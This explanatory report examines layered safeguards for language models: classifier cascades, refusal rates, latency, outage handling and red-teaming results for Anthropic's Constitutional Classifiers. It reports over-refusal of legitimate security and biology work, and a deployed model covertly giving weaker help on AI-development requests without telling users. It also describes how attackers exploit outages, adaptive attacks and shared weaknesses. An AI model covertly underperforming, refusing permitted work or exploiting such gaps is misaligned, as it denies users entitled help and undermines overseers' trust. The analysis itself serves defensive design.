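The same document reports that Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking the technique added refusals for programmers while denying attackers little.

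Whether a refusal counts as false depends on the company's policy. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It intends to block the first two, and the second includes penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's system with permission. It also blocks a large fraction of the third category as a safety margin. Only blocks in the benign category are plainly mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, so a penetration tester's blocked request wouldn't count as a false positive, even if the work is lawful.

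The boundaries are also not entirely consistent. That list counts reverse engineering of malware as a benign use, but an Anthropic support page warns that the company's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the rules that define harmful biology, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology requests were then switched to a weaker model about 85% less often.

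This is a large improvement for people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing requests more accurately and how much from a looser boundary. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. This is milder than a refusal, but researchers who need the stronger model's abilities don't get them.

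Users can report a false refusal only if they notice it. Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give less effective help with requests about developing frontier language models, without telling users. After protests, Anthropic apologised and said it would make that safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Hidden interventions like this would not appear in any count of refusals.

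Anthropic and OpenAI are both turning to identity verification to reduce refusals for professionals. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may affect security staff while it calibrates its classifiers, and it offers approved users more permissive access. Qualifying professionals face fewer blocks under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In life sciences, Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in an access programme it is setting up with the US government, but its Fable models still block professional biology and drug development work.

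An attacker and a defender may send exactly the same words, and even a better classifier cannot then tell them apart. Verifying users helps because a checked identity is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. If misuse is also rarer among verified users, the operator can reasonably loosen the thresholds for them.

Vetted access has drawbacks for users, however. Anthropic requires participants in its cyber programme to let it retain their data, with some exceptions, and they must apply for approval, which someone in the middle of an incident has no time to do. Approved users can still be refused. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that some safeguards still apply after approval, and asks users to send its support staff the details of any clearly defensive request that was blocked.

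## How do delay and computing cost add up, and what does a cascade save?

Even when a harmless request passes every layer, the user waits for the checks and the operator pays to run them. If a fixed rule takes 2 milliseconds, a small classifier 30 and a guard model 300, the user waits 332 milliseconds when they run in sequence and 300, the time of the slowest, when they run in parallel. Running them in parallel saves little time here because the guard model takes nearly all of it. With three such guard models, it would cut the wait from 900 milliseconds to 300.

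An early refusal makes the remaining checks unnecessary, but early refusals are rare because nearly all traffic is harmless. A cascade may save little even on attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed four layers that needed little computation before the guard model, but those layers could have blocked at most 37 of the 800 attack prompts, leaving at least 763 for the guard model to check.

### The slow tail

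Checks sometimes take much longer than usual. Suppose five checks run in parallel and each is slow 1% of the time. The user waits if any of them is slow, so if they slow down independently, the share of delayed requests is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If the checks all slow down at the same moments, perhaps because they share a server, only 1% of requests are slow. Correlation lowers the total here, as it does with false refusals. If the checks were independent, each could be slow only 0.2% of the time to keep the total at 1%.

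Slow checks are more likely to delay an agent's task than a single question. A task with twenty steps and five checks at each step runs a hundred checks. If each check has an independent 1% chance of being slow, about 63% of such tasks would have at least one slow check.

### Measured delays

According to *How much latency do runtime AI guardrails add?* (2026), by the security vendor Akto, pattern checks add roughly a few milliseconds, small classifiers add tens of milliseconds, and language models prompted for a verdict add hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. The May 2026 results in *Safety Guardrail Classification on 630-scenario real-world benchmark (independent set)*, a Wizwand page that collects benchmark scores, cover a similar range.

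| System | Median delay | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust | 2 ms | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| AgentTrust with a language-model judge | 9 ms | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model | 1,271 ms | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| NeMo Guardrails, using DeepSeek-V3 | 4,315 ms | 98.4% | 0% |

The slowest system was also useless in this test because it flagged nearly everything. The median of 9 milliseconds in the second row is suspiciously short for a language model, probably because the judge examined fewer than half of the cases, so the median case never reached it. Delays also depend on hardware and load, so only the orders of magnitude are likely to hold elsewhere.

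Some guard models write out their reasoning one token at a time before giving a verdict, which can account for much of their delay. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, started from a guard that writes an argument that a request is safe, then an argument that it is unsafe, and compares the two. They trained a version that replaces this text with 32 placeholder tokens, which the model processes in a single pass. This version ran 19.4 times as fast as the original on single requests and 10.9 times as fast on batches of 50, with similar accuracy.

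### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, but an operator can't do this if it holds back the whole answer for an output check. A 400-token answer written at 50 tokens a second would then appear after eight seconds, plus the time for the check. If the system streams the answer and stops when the check flags it, the user waits less but has already seen the text shown before the flag. Holding and checking 25 tokens at a time is a compromise that keeps the user about half a second behind the model.

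For streaming to work, a classifier has to judge an unfinished answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one to predict at every token whether the complete answer would be harmful. Repeated predictions add a risk of false refusals, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues, who developed the successor system, therefore smooth their probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't cut off the answer.

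Stopping a flagged answer also depends on ordinary software working correctly. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### When a check is unavailable

A check may give no verdict because its server has failed or the check has exceeded a time limit. The system must then either refuse the request, which engineers call failing closed, or proceed without the check, which they call failing open.

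If a system fails closed, meaning it refuses a request whenever a check is unavailable, every fault can cause a false refusal. If five checks are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, at least one is down about 0.5% of the time. Those outages alone would cause ten times the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its newest classifier system. A strict time limit adds more refusals. If each check independently exceeds the limit 1% of the time, 4.9% of requests will lack at least one verdict.

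Failing open keeps the service running with a weaker stack. Without the guard model, the main attack's success rate against Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack rose from 2% to 57%. If the guard model were down for one request in a thousand, the average success rate would hardly change. But attackers can keep trying until an outage occurs, and any attacker who can slow the check can cause one.

Checks that run on the same server go down together. An operator that fails closed, refusing requests whenever a check is down, therefore refuses fewer requests in total than if the outages came at different times. If the operator fails open, a shared outage leaves only the model's own safety training in place.

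An operator can also vary the choice by request, for instance by refusing only requests on dangerous subjects, or by sending unchecked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag. Cunningham and colleagues call reliable infrastructure a security requirement. They found during development and testing that software faults could let attacks through however good the classifiers were, and they recommend end-to-end testing.

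### What a cascade costs

A cascade avoids running the expensive check on everything. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the costs of checking one request with the first and second detectors, and let *e* be the share of requests that the first detector escalates to the second. Every request incurs the first cost, and a share *e* of them also incurs the second, so

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

This assumes that escalated requests are of typical length. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are times, the formula also gives the average delay, though most users wait only for the first detector and the rest wait for both.

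In one of Anthropic's cascades, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If *c*₂ is 1, the average compute is 0.333 + 0.1, or 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

By this calculation, running the second stage on all traffic would use 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. Escalating fewer requests would add little to the saving, because even with no escalation the cascade would use 0.333 times as much compute as running the second stage on all traffic. To cut compute by more than a factor of three, the operator needs a first stage that uses less of it.

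A probe needs about as little computation as a first stage can. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. With *c*₁ close to zero, the cascade's computation is roughly *e* × *c*₂, so for a given second stage it depends almost entirely on the share escalated.

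That share depends on what the first stage is designed to detect. OpenAI's first tier selects conversations by topic, so it also escalates harmless biology questions, whereas Anthropic's is designed to detect harmful exchanges. A topic filter adds little computation when few users discuss the topic, but a cybersecurity filter on a service for programmers might escalate a large part of the traffic. Cascades are also in use outside AI laboratories. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash moderates chat by using fast models to settle obvious cases and a language model to score the others.

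### A cascade reverses the any-layer veto

Under the any-layer veto, one flag is enough for a refusal. In a simple cascade both detectors have to flag a request, because the second never receives what the first lets through. A harmful request therefore succeeds if either detector misses it. Adding the two miss rates counts requests that both would miss twice, so

cascade's miss rate = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − joint miss rate

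The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that both detectors flag. Suppose a sensitive first detector misses 1% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones, a more selective second detector misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 1% | 10% |
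| Second detector alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any-layer veto | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| Cascade | 10.9% | 0.1% |

Correlation also has the opposite effect in a cascade. With the veto, an operator wants detectors that miss different requests, but a cascade misses fewer requests when the detectors' misses overlap. If the second detector missed everything that the first missed, the cascade would miss 10% instead of 10.9%. Shared false alarms, however, make the cascade refuse more harmless requests. If the first detector flagged every harmless request that the second flags, the cascade would refuse 1% of harmless requests, no better than the second detector alone.

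If the second detector's verdict is final, a cascade misses at least as many harmful requests as that detector would alone. The operator saves computing and usually avoids some false refusals, which leaves room to lower the second detector's threshold.

The first detector's misses matter most, because no later stage of the cascade can correct them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a cybersecurity example in which a probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long requests, presumably because the harmless text diluted the signal. As a first stage, it would have kept nearly all of those attacks from reaching the second. A probe that bases its score on the most suspicious stretch of text missed only 3%. Attackers can also target the first stage. If Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle probe had been the first stage, at the same threshold, the guard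 model would have checked none of the prompts adapted to that probe.

The Gemini researchers use a cascade in which a probe scores each request against two thresholds. Requests below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. The researchers measured a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The probe alone scored 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%. The cascade had a lower error than either when Flash handled about 8% of requests. Sending Flash more than the best share increased the error, which means the probe was more reliable than Flash where the probe's score was extreme.

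A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is convincing because so few requests reach Flash. The gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The tests covered only requests, not answers, and the researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

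The most detailed account of a commercial cascade comes from Anthropic, which first published its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. They trained two classifiers on these examples, one for requests and one for answers.

Red-teamers, who try to break a system to find its weaknesses, tested a prototype. They could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten test questions. None of the 183 active participants found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed.

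Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of the system's layers. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the first two layers. This is good evidence that layering helps against a fixed set of prompts, but nobody adapted the prompts to each combination.

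An improved version cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

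### Four systems compared

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is the successor. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- the last generation, with separate input and output classifiers
- a single exchange classifier for both request and answer
- a two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers, in which a smaller model screens all traffic
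- the production system, in which a probe screens all traffic and a classifier helps to judge the exchanges it escalates.

An attack counts here as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Computing cost is relative to that of the previous generation of safeguards.

| System | Model protected | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
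|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The two-stage cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, partly because its second-stage classifier was updated. Cunningham and colleagues say that the updated classifier alone gives a threefold reduction, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. This is somewhat below the 2.3 from the formula, perhaps because the published inputs are rounded.

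Replacing the first stage with a probe, which escalates about 5.5% of traffic, cut compute by another factor of eight. The updated classifier would use about 50 units of compute on the table's scale if it checked all traffic, so the formula predicts about 2.8 for the production system, reasonably close to the reported 3.5. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

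The cascade also makes an outage more serious. If the classifier failed and the system refused every exchange that the probe escalated, refusals would rise from 0.05% of traffic to 5.5%. Letting the probe decide alone, with a stricter threshold, might be a better fallback, since the probe works whenever the model does.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures come from different constitutions and different samples of traffic. The drop is about a third when measured against the last-generation system in the table, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The production system refused slightly more than the other two newer systems.

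Red-teaming found fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per query in the newer systems, but the counts are small. If the production system were no more robust than the last generation, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. The evidence that they improve on the last generation is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking among them.

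The tests also differed in ways that the rates don't correct for. The systems protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little for the first two because the classifiers mostly determine how robust a system is. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal attacks and gave participants sample questions with marking criteria. Clearer guidance and stronger incentives should make vulnerabilities easier to find, which counts in favour of the newer systems, but nobody knows whether the new questions were harder.

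Participants found four attacks on the last generation that drew answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours of work, and none on the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody found a fully detailed universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade during the bounty programme either, but expert testers outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production system's result is therefore encouraging but provisional.

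### Why a probe and a classifier worked well together

The production system doesn't discard the probe's score once it has escalated an exchange. It combines the two detectors' scores before any threshold applies:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Unlike a simple cascade, this one can perform better than its second stage, because the probe's evidence may lead it to flag a case that the classifier alone would have passed.

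Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching the larger of two external classifiers. Averaging the two classifiers' scores helped modestly. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier worked best, and running this pair as a cascade was more robust than using the larger classifier alone and took about a hundredth of the compute.

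Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to diversity. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's was lower than that between the two external classifiers' scores, even though all three were trained on much the same examples. Rank correlation covers all the scores, not just the misses, so it isn't the φ of the earlier formulas. The better evidence for diversity is that the combination stopped more attacks. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which can make a result look better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well.

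Karne found that stacking detectors barely helped. The two results look contradictory, but the studies combined very different detectors:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Karne |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's training data | Exchanges generated for the forbidden subjects | 3,000 general safety prompts |
| Harm covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Many kinds |
| What the detectors examine | Request and answer | Request only |
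| Main way of combining | Averaging scores | Any-layer veto |
| Test set | Attacks by human red-teamers | Requests that the model answers only in softer wording |

The quality of the probes may matter most. When Karne set the linear probe to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests, the rate Anthropic used, it missed 338 of the 344 softened requests. A detector that catches almost nothing adds little when combined with another. Karne's test set is also especially hard for probes, because they read the activations of the same model that answered these requests.

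Karne's results for averaging are less discouraging than those for the veto. Only one pair beat the best single detector, but seven of the 21 beat the better of their own two members. One of the seven combined a linear probe, which missed 270 requests alone, with the guard model Qwen3Guard, which missed 245. Together they missed 225. Averaging helped only when the two members' separate totals were within 25 of each other. Some of the gains are small enough to be chance, but the pattern fits Anthropic's result, where the probe was nearly as good as the classifier it was combined with.

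Karne's two probes gained slightly more from each other, even though both read the same model. Together they missed 232, compared with 259 for the better one alone, so the pattern doesn't show that probes are especially good partners. An operator who can train a probe and a classifier for one narrow subject, and who checks answers as well as requests, has reason to expect a result like Anthropic's. An operator who combines ready-made detectors of unequal quality should expect something closer to Karne's.

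## How should a set of safeguards be chosen and tested?

Operators of language models can borrow much of the method that engineers use to design shutdown systems for refineries and chemical plants. These systems stop the process when something goes wrong, such as the pressure in a vessel rising too high. If a system fails to act, people may die. If it acts when nothing is wrong, the plant loses production. The first error corresponds to a miss, and the second to a false refusal. Engineers set a target for each error before they decide how many sensors to install and how many must detect a problem to trigger a shutdown.

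### How shutdown systems vote

In *M*-of-*N* voting, a plant with *N* sensors shuts down when at least *M* of them signal it to. Kenexis' guide *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) compares four arrangements of the same switch.

| Switches that must call for a shutdown | Fails to act when needed | Needless shutdowns, compared with one switch |
|---|---|---|
| One, the only one installed | 3.3% | the same |
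| One of two | 0.14% | twice as many |
| Two of two | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| Two of three | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

One-of-two voting works like the any-layer veto, and two-of-two voting works like a simple cascade. Each greatly reduces one kind of error and doubles the other. Two-of-three voting makes both kinds of error less often than a single switch does, so it is popular in plants that need high safety but cannot tolerate many needless shutdowns. It is also the most complicated and costly of these four arrangements. In one-of-three voting, any of three sensors can stop the process. According to PTQ (2024), a trade magazine, this makes failures to act much rarer but does little to reduce needless shutdowns.

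The figure for one-of-two voting is 0.14%, slightly worse than the 0.11% predicted by multiplying 3.3% by 3.3%. Nothing connects the two switches, but each is more likely to be broken the longer it has gone without an inspection, so both are most likely to be broken just before the next one. This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect, with time since inspection in place of difficulty.

Kenexis' figures appear to leave out common causes. If 5% of failures had a common cause (a beta factor of 5%), the failure rate for one-of-two voting would roughly double, from 0.14% to 0.30%. Common causes also make needless shutdowns rarer under this rule, according to exida, a firm that specialises in safety systems. Under two-of-two voting, as in a cascade, common causes make failures rarer and needless shutdowns more frequent.

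### Three detectors under three rules

Suppose an operator has three detectors that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the two-of-three rule misses 2.8% of harmful requests (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), since it fails when at least two detectors miss the same request. The last two columns of the table below use a beta factor of 0.1 for both kinds of error.

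| Detectors that must object | Missed, independent | Wrongly refused, independent | Missed, β = 0.1 | Wrongly refused, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 2.97% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 25.6% | 0.1% |

Failures with a common cause increase errors most where redundancy was expected to reduce them most. Under the one-of-three rule, 1% of harmful requests now get past all three detectors for a shared reason, so misses rise about elevenfold. Under the two-of-three rule, misses hardly change, but errors on harmless requests quadruple, so the rule loses much of its advantage there.

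The rules in the table are hard to compare because they refuse such different numbers of harmless requests. A fairer comparison sets the thresholds so that every arrangement refuses 1% of harmless requests in total. If the detectors are independent and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, the miss rate is then 10% for a single detector, 0.63% when any one of three detectors can trigger a refusal, 0.12% when two must agree and 0.72% when all three must. The two-of-three rule misses the least of these because it ignores a false alarm from a single detector, so the operator can set each detector to flag considerably more requests. Averaging the three scores before applying a threshold would lower the miss rate further, to about 0.004%. Real detectors will not perform this well, but the example shows that an operator should choose the voting rule and the thresholds together.

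Majority voting suits detectors of similar quality. If a guard model misses 3% of harmful requests and two filters each miss 72%, a two-of-three rule misses 53% even with independent errors, because both filters miss about half of the requests the guard catches. The any-layer veto would miss 1.6%. Tunctürk and colleagues similarly found that majority voting protected against the weakest of their three models but did not clearly beat the best.

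They also considered faults in the vote-counter. If it failed in 5% of cases, voting would lose most of its advantage even over the middle model, and adding more models would not help. They suggest having a person review cases where the models disagree, which reduces reliance on the vote-counter, although the person can also make mistakes.

Relaxing the veto in any way helps an attacker. Under the two-of-three rule, an attacker only has to get past the two easiest detectors, and if all three must object to block something, getting past one is enough. An operator might reasonably keep the veto for the most serious harms, where a miss is far worse than a refusal, and use voting or averaged scores for the rest.

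### When two layers count as one

A shutdown system is usually one of several protections around a plant. Engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether the whole set is adequate. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, multiply this by the probability that each protection fails, and compare the result with the risk they are willing to accept. If a tank starts to overfill once in ten years and two protections each fail one time in ten, the tank will overflow about once in a thousand years.

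This multiplication often misleads people about language models, but here rules restrict its use. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, requires every layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from any other layer. A tank's high-level alarm fails this test by itself, because somebody still has to close a valve. A monitor that marks a chatbot conversation for review the next morning also fails, because the user has already read the answer by then. It can still count as protection against that user's later attempts if the reviewers can suspend the account.

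In the simplest form of the analysis, a layer gets no separate credit if it shares a sensor, an operator or a valve with another layer. A more detailed form allows "sufficient" independence, but only after engineers have worked through how each part could fail. A layer is auditable if the operator keeps testing it to detect any decline in its performance.

Few language-model stacks would pass the strict test, because an activation probe and the model's own refusals depend on the same network, and two guard models may share training examples. *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites a standard against sharing a device between control and protection if its failure could both create the danger and disable the protection. The standard allows an exception when an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The probe conflicts with the general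 rule because an attack that alters the model's activations can both make the model answer and lower the probe's score.

The guidance credits a person who responds to an ordinary alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, however good that person is. It grades a second person's check by whether the checker has any reason to notice what the first person missed, and gives no credit if nobody can name such a reason. It also warns that people may take less care when they know someone will check their work. By these criteria, a reviewer who receives a classifier's verdict along with the conversation is a weaker check than one who judges the conversation before seeing the verdict.

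Engineers often break these rules. In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined 15 analyses that operators of fuel depots and similar sites had submitted to the regulator, and they remark that the method is harder than it looks. Many of the analyses failed to show that their layers were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller seemed to serve more than one layer. Five of the 15 multiplied two failure probabilities of 19% to get 3.6%, but if those layers always failed together, the right figure would be 19%. Only one analysis included a test of how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions, and that test varied a single number.

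*Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) points out that giving no credit to layers that share a part is too pessimistic, just as assuming they are independent is too optimistic. Plant engineers have to live with this dilemma because tanks overflow too rarely to show how much each layer helps. An operator of a language model can mostly avoid it by sending thousands of harmful requests through the layers and counting how many each one stops that the others miss.

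### Choosing the layers

An operator should set limits on false refusals and delay before evaluating any product, because each new layer tends to seem acceptable on its own. The limits should cover the whole stack and each important group of users.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for farmers, who often ask about pesticides, fertiliser and fuel. (All numbers here are invented.) The company decides that its safeguards together may refuse at most 1% of harmless requests overall and 3% for any group of customers, and may delay the start of an answer by at most a second. It now has a safety-trained model, which refuses 0.1% of harmless requests, and a guard model that checks requests and refuses another 0.5%.

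The next step is to collect the harmful requests that the current stack answers, since a candidate can add protection only on those. This takes a large test set. Gemma answered only 60 of Karne's 647 harmful requests in their original wording, even with eight tries at each and no detector in front of it. The company therefore starts with 5,000 harmful requests, and its stack gives harmful answers to 400 of them. It compares four candidates on half of the 5,000, including 200 of those 400.

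| Candidate | Recall on a public benchmark | Caught, of the 200 | Further harmless requests refused | Caught by loosening the present guard to refuse as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second guard model | 95% | 24 | 0.4% | 44 |
| Answer classifier | 88% | 110 | 0.3% | 36 |
| Activation probe | 85% | 50 | 0.3% | 36 |
| Fixed rules | 30% | 22 | 0.05% | 8 |

Operators are most likely to skip the comparison in the last column. It takes a few minutes, because they already have the detector and only need to change its threshold. The second guard model has the highest recall on the benchmark, but the company rejects it because it catches fewer of the 200 requests than the current guard would with a looser threshold. Karne's best pair of detectors narrowly passed the same test.

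A diversity measure such as φ would be a poor substitute for these counts. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier research on combined classifiers that found such measures track the combination's accuracy only imperfectly.

After the company adds the answer classifier, 90 of the 200 harmful requests still get through. The company then has to test the remaining candidates again, because the classifier may already catch the requests they caught. The probe now catches only 9 of the 90 and refuses a further 0.25% of harmless requests, which would exceed the limit. The fixed rules catch 14 and refuse a further 0.04%. If the new classifier were instead loosened to refuse that many more harmless requests, it would catch only 4 more, so the company adds the rules. The stack now refuses 0.94% of harmless requests and answers 76 of the 2,500 harmful ones, or 3.0%, down from 8%.

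That figure slightly overstates how well the new stack works, because the company chose the safeguards using the same requests. On the half it had set aside, the new stack answers 84 of 2,500 requests, or 3.4%.

### Testing the assembled stack

None of those requests came from someone trying to defeat the new stack. The company has to attack the assembled system, because results for separate layers can make it look safer than it is. It should also use more than one kind of attacker, because the strongest layer can depend on the attack.

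The developer also has to decide how capable an attacker its safeguards should stop. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) explains that US regulators specify the number and abilities of the attackers a nuclear site must be able to defeat, with a stronger specification for weapons facilities than for power stations. Mock attackers then test the defences from time to time. Bunn says that setting this specification is inevitably political, because it determines how much the operator pays and how much risk everyone else accepts. Setting one for a chatbot is political for the same reason, although developers seldom describe it that way. It is more useful to report that a set of safeguards withstands 40 hours of work by an expert than to report that it is 97% effective.

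The farming company tests its stack against three kinds of attacker, using the same set of harmful tasks. People who replay published attacks succeed on 2% of the tasks, an automated attack that adapts to the stack succeeds on 15%, and experienced testers with 40 hours succeed on 35%. At least one of the three succeeds on 41% of the tasks, which is the figure to report for a determined attacker.

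The testers succeeded most often in long conversations, and the company finds that the guard model and the answer classifier both process only the latest exchange. Another detector with the same limitation would miss the same attacks, so the company instead gives the answer classifier the whole conversation. This takes more computing, but the testers' success rate falls to 12%.

The company also has to test the stack on ordinary traffic. For a week it runs the stack without letting it refuse anything new, and records what the stack would have refused. The total is 0.9%, which is within the limit, but the rate for pest-control contractors is 7%, more than double what the company allows. Retraining the answer classifier with some of the contractors' harmless questions brings their rate down to 2.5%. The company then has to repeat the attacks, because the retrained classifier may miss some that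 the earlier version caught.

### One strong layer or several weak ones

The procedure can end with many layers or few, and there is a reasonable case for few. An attacker who can defeat one mediocre filter can often defeat the next with little more effort. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model alone stopped far more of the main attacks than their six weaker layers combined. They also cite work on combined classifiers in which an attacker who targets a property shared by all of them defeats the whole set with no more effort than defeating one. Staff and money are also limited, and a developer who maintains seven filters may neglect the one that stops most of the attacks. Retraining a single guard improved detection of Karne's softened requests far more than any combination of unmodified detectors did.

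The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra protection can create danger. He was writing after the attacks of September 2001 had led to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities. He describes three ways in which redundancy can backfire.

Adding a part can cause the others to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* gives Sagan's example of an aircraft whose engines sometimes explode or catch fire when they fail. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too. Suppose each engine fails once in a thousand flights, and the aircraft can fly on one. With one engine, 100 flights in 100,000 end in disaster. With two, about 80 do, and with three, about 120, so the aircraft is more dangerous with three engines than with one.

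People also do less when they believe that others will do the work. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman illustrates this with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews.

Sagan's remaining mechanism is overconfidence. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers worried that the cold would stop a rubber seal in a booster rocket from working. Managers who had been ready to postpone the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them that there was a second seal behind the first, but the cold disabled both.

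All three problems can also arise with language models. Layers that change the request can interfere with one another, and every added component is more software that can fail. People who build and review detectors may be less careful because other detectors exist, and a team that trains the model may worry less about a weakness if it expects a classifier to cover it. Overconfidence seems the most serious of the three. A developer that multiplies miss rates may release a more capable model than its safeguards can handle. Like the Challenger managers, it would be relying on a second layer that the same conditions can defeat.

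Norman adds that conscientious people work around protections that stop them from doing their work. When users switch to an open model after a refusal, as Hugging Face did, none of the operator's safeguards apply.

Bunn's main objection in a reply to Sagan is that Sagan's conclusion depends on invented numbers. In Sagan's model of slacking, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

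| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

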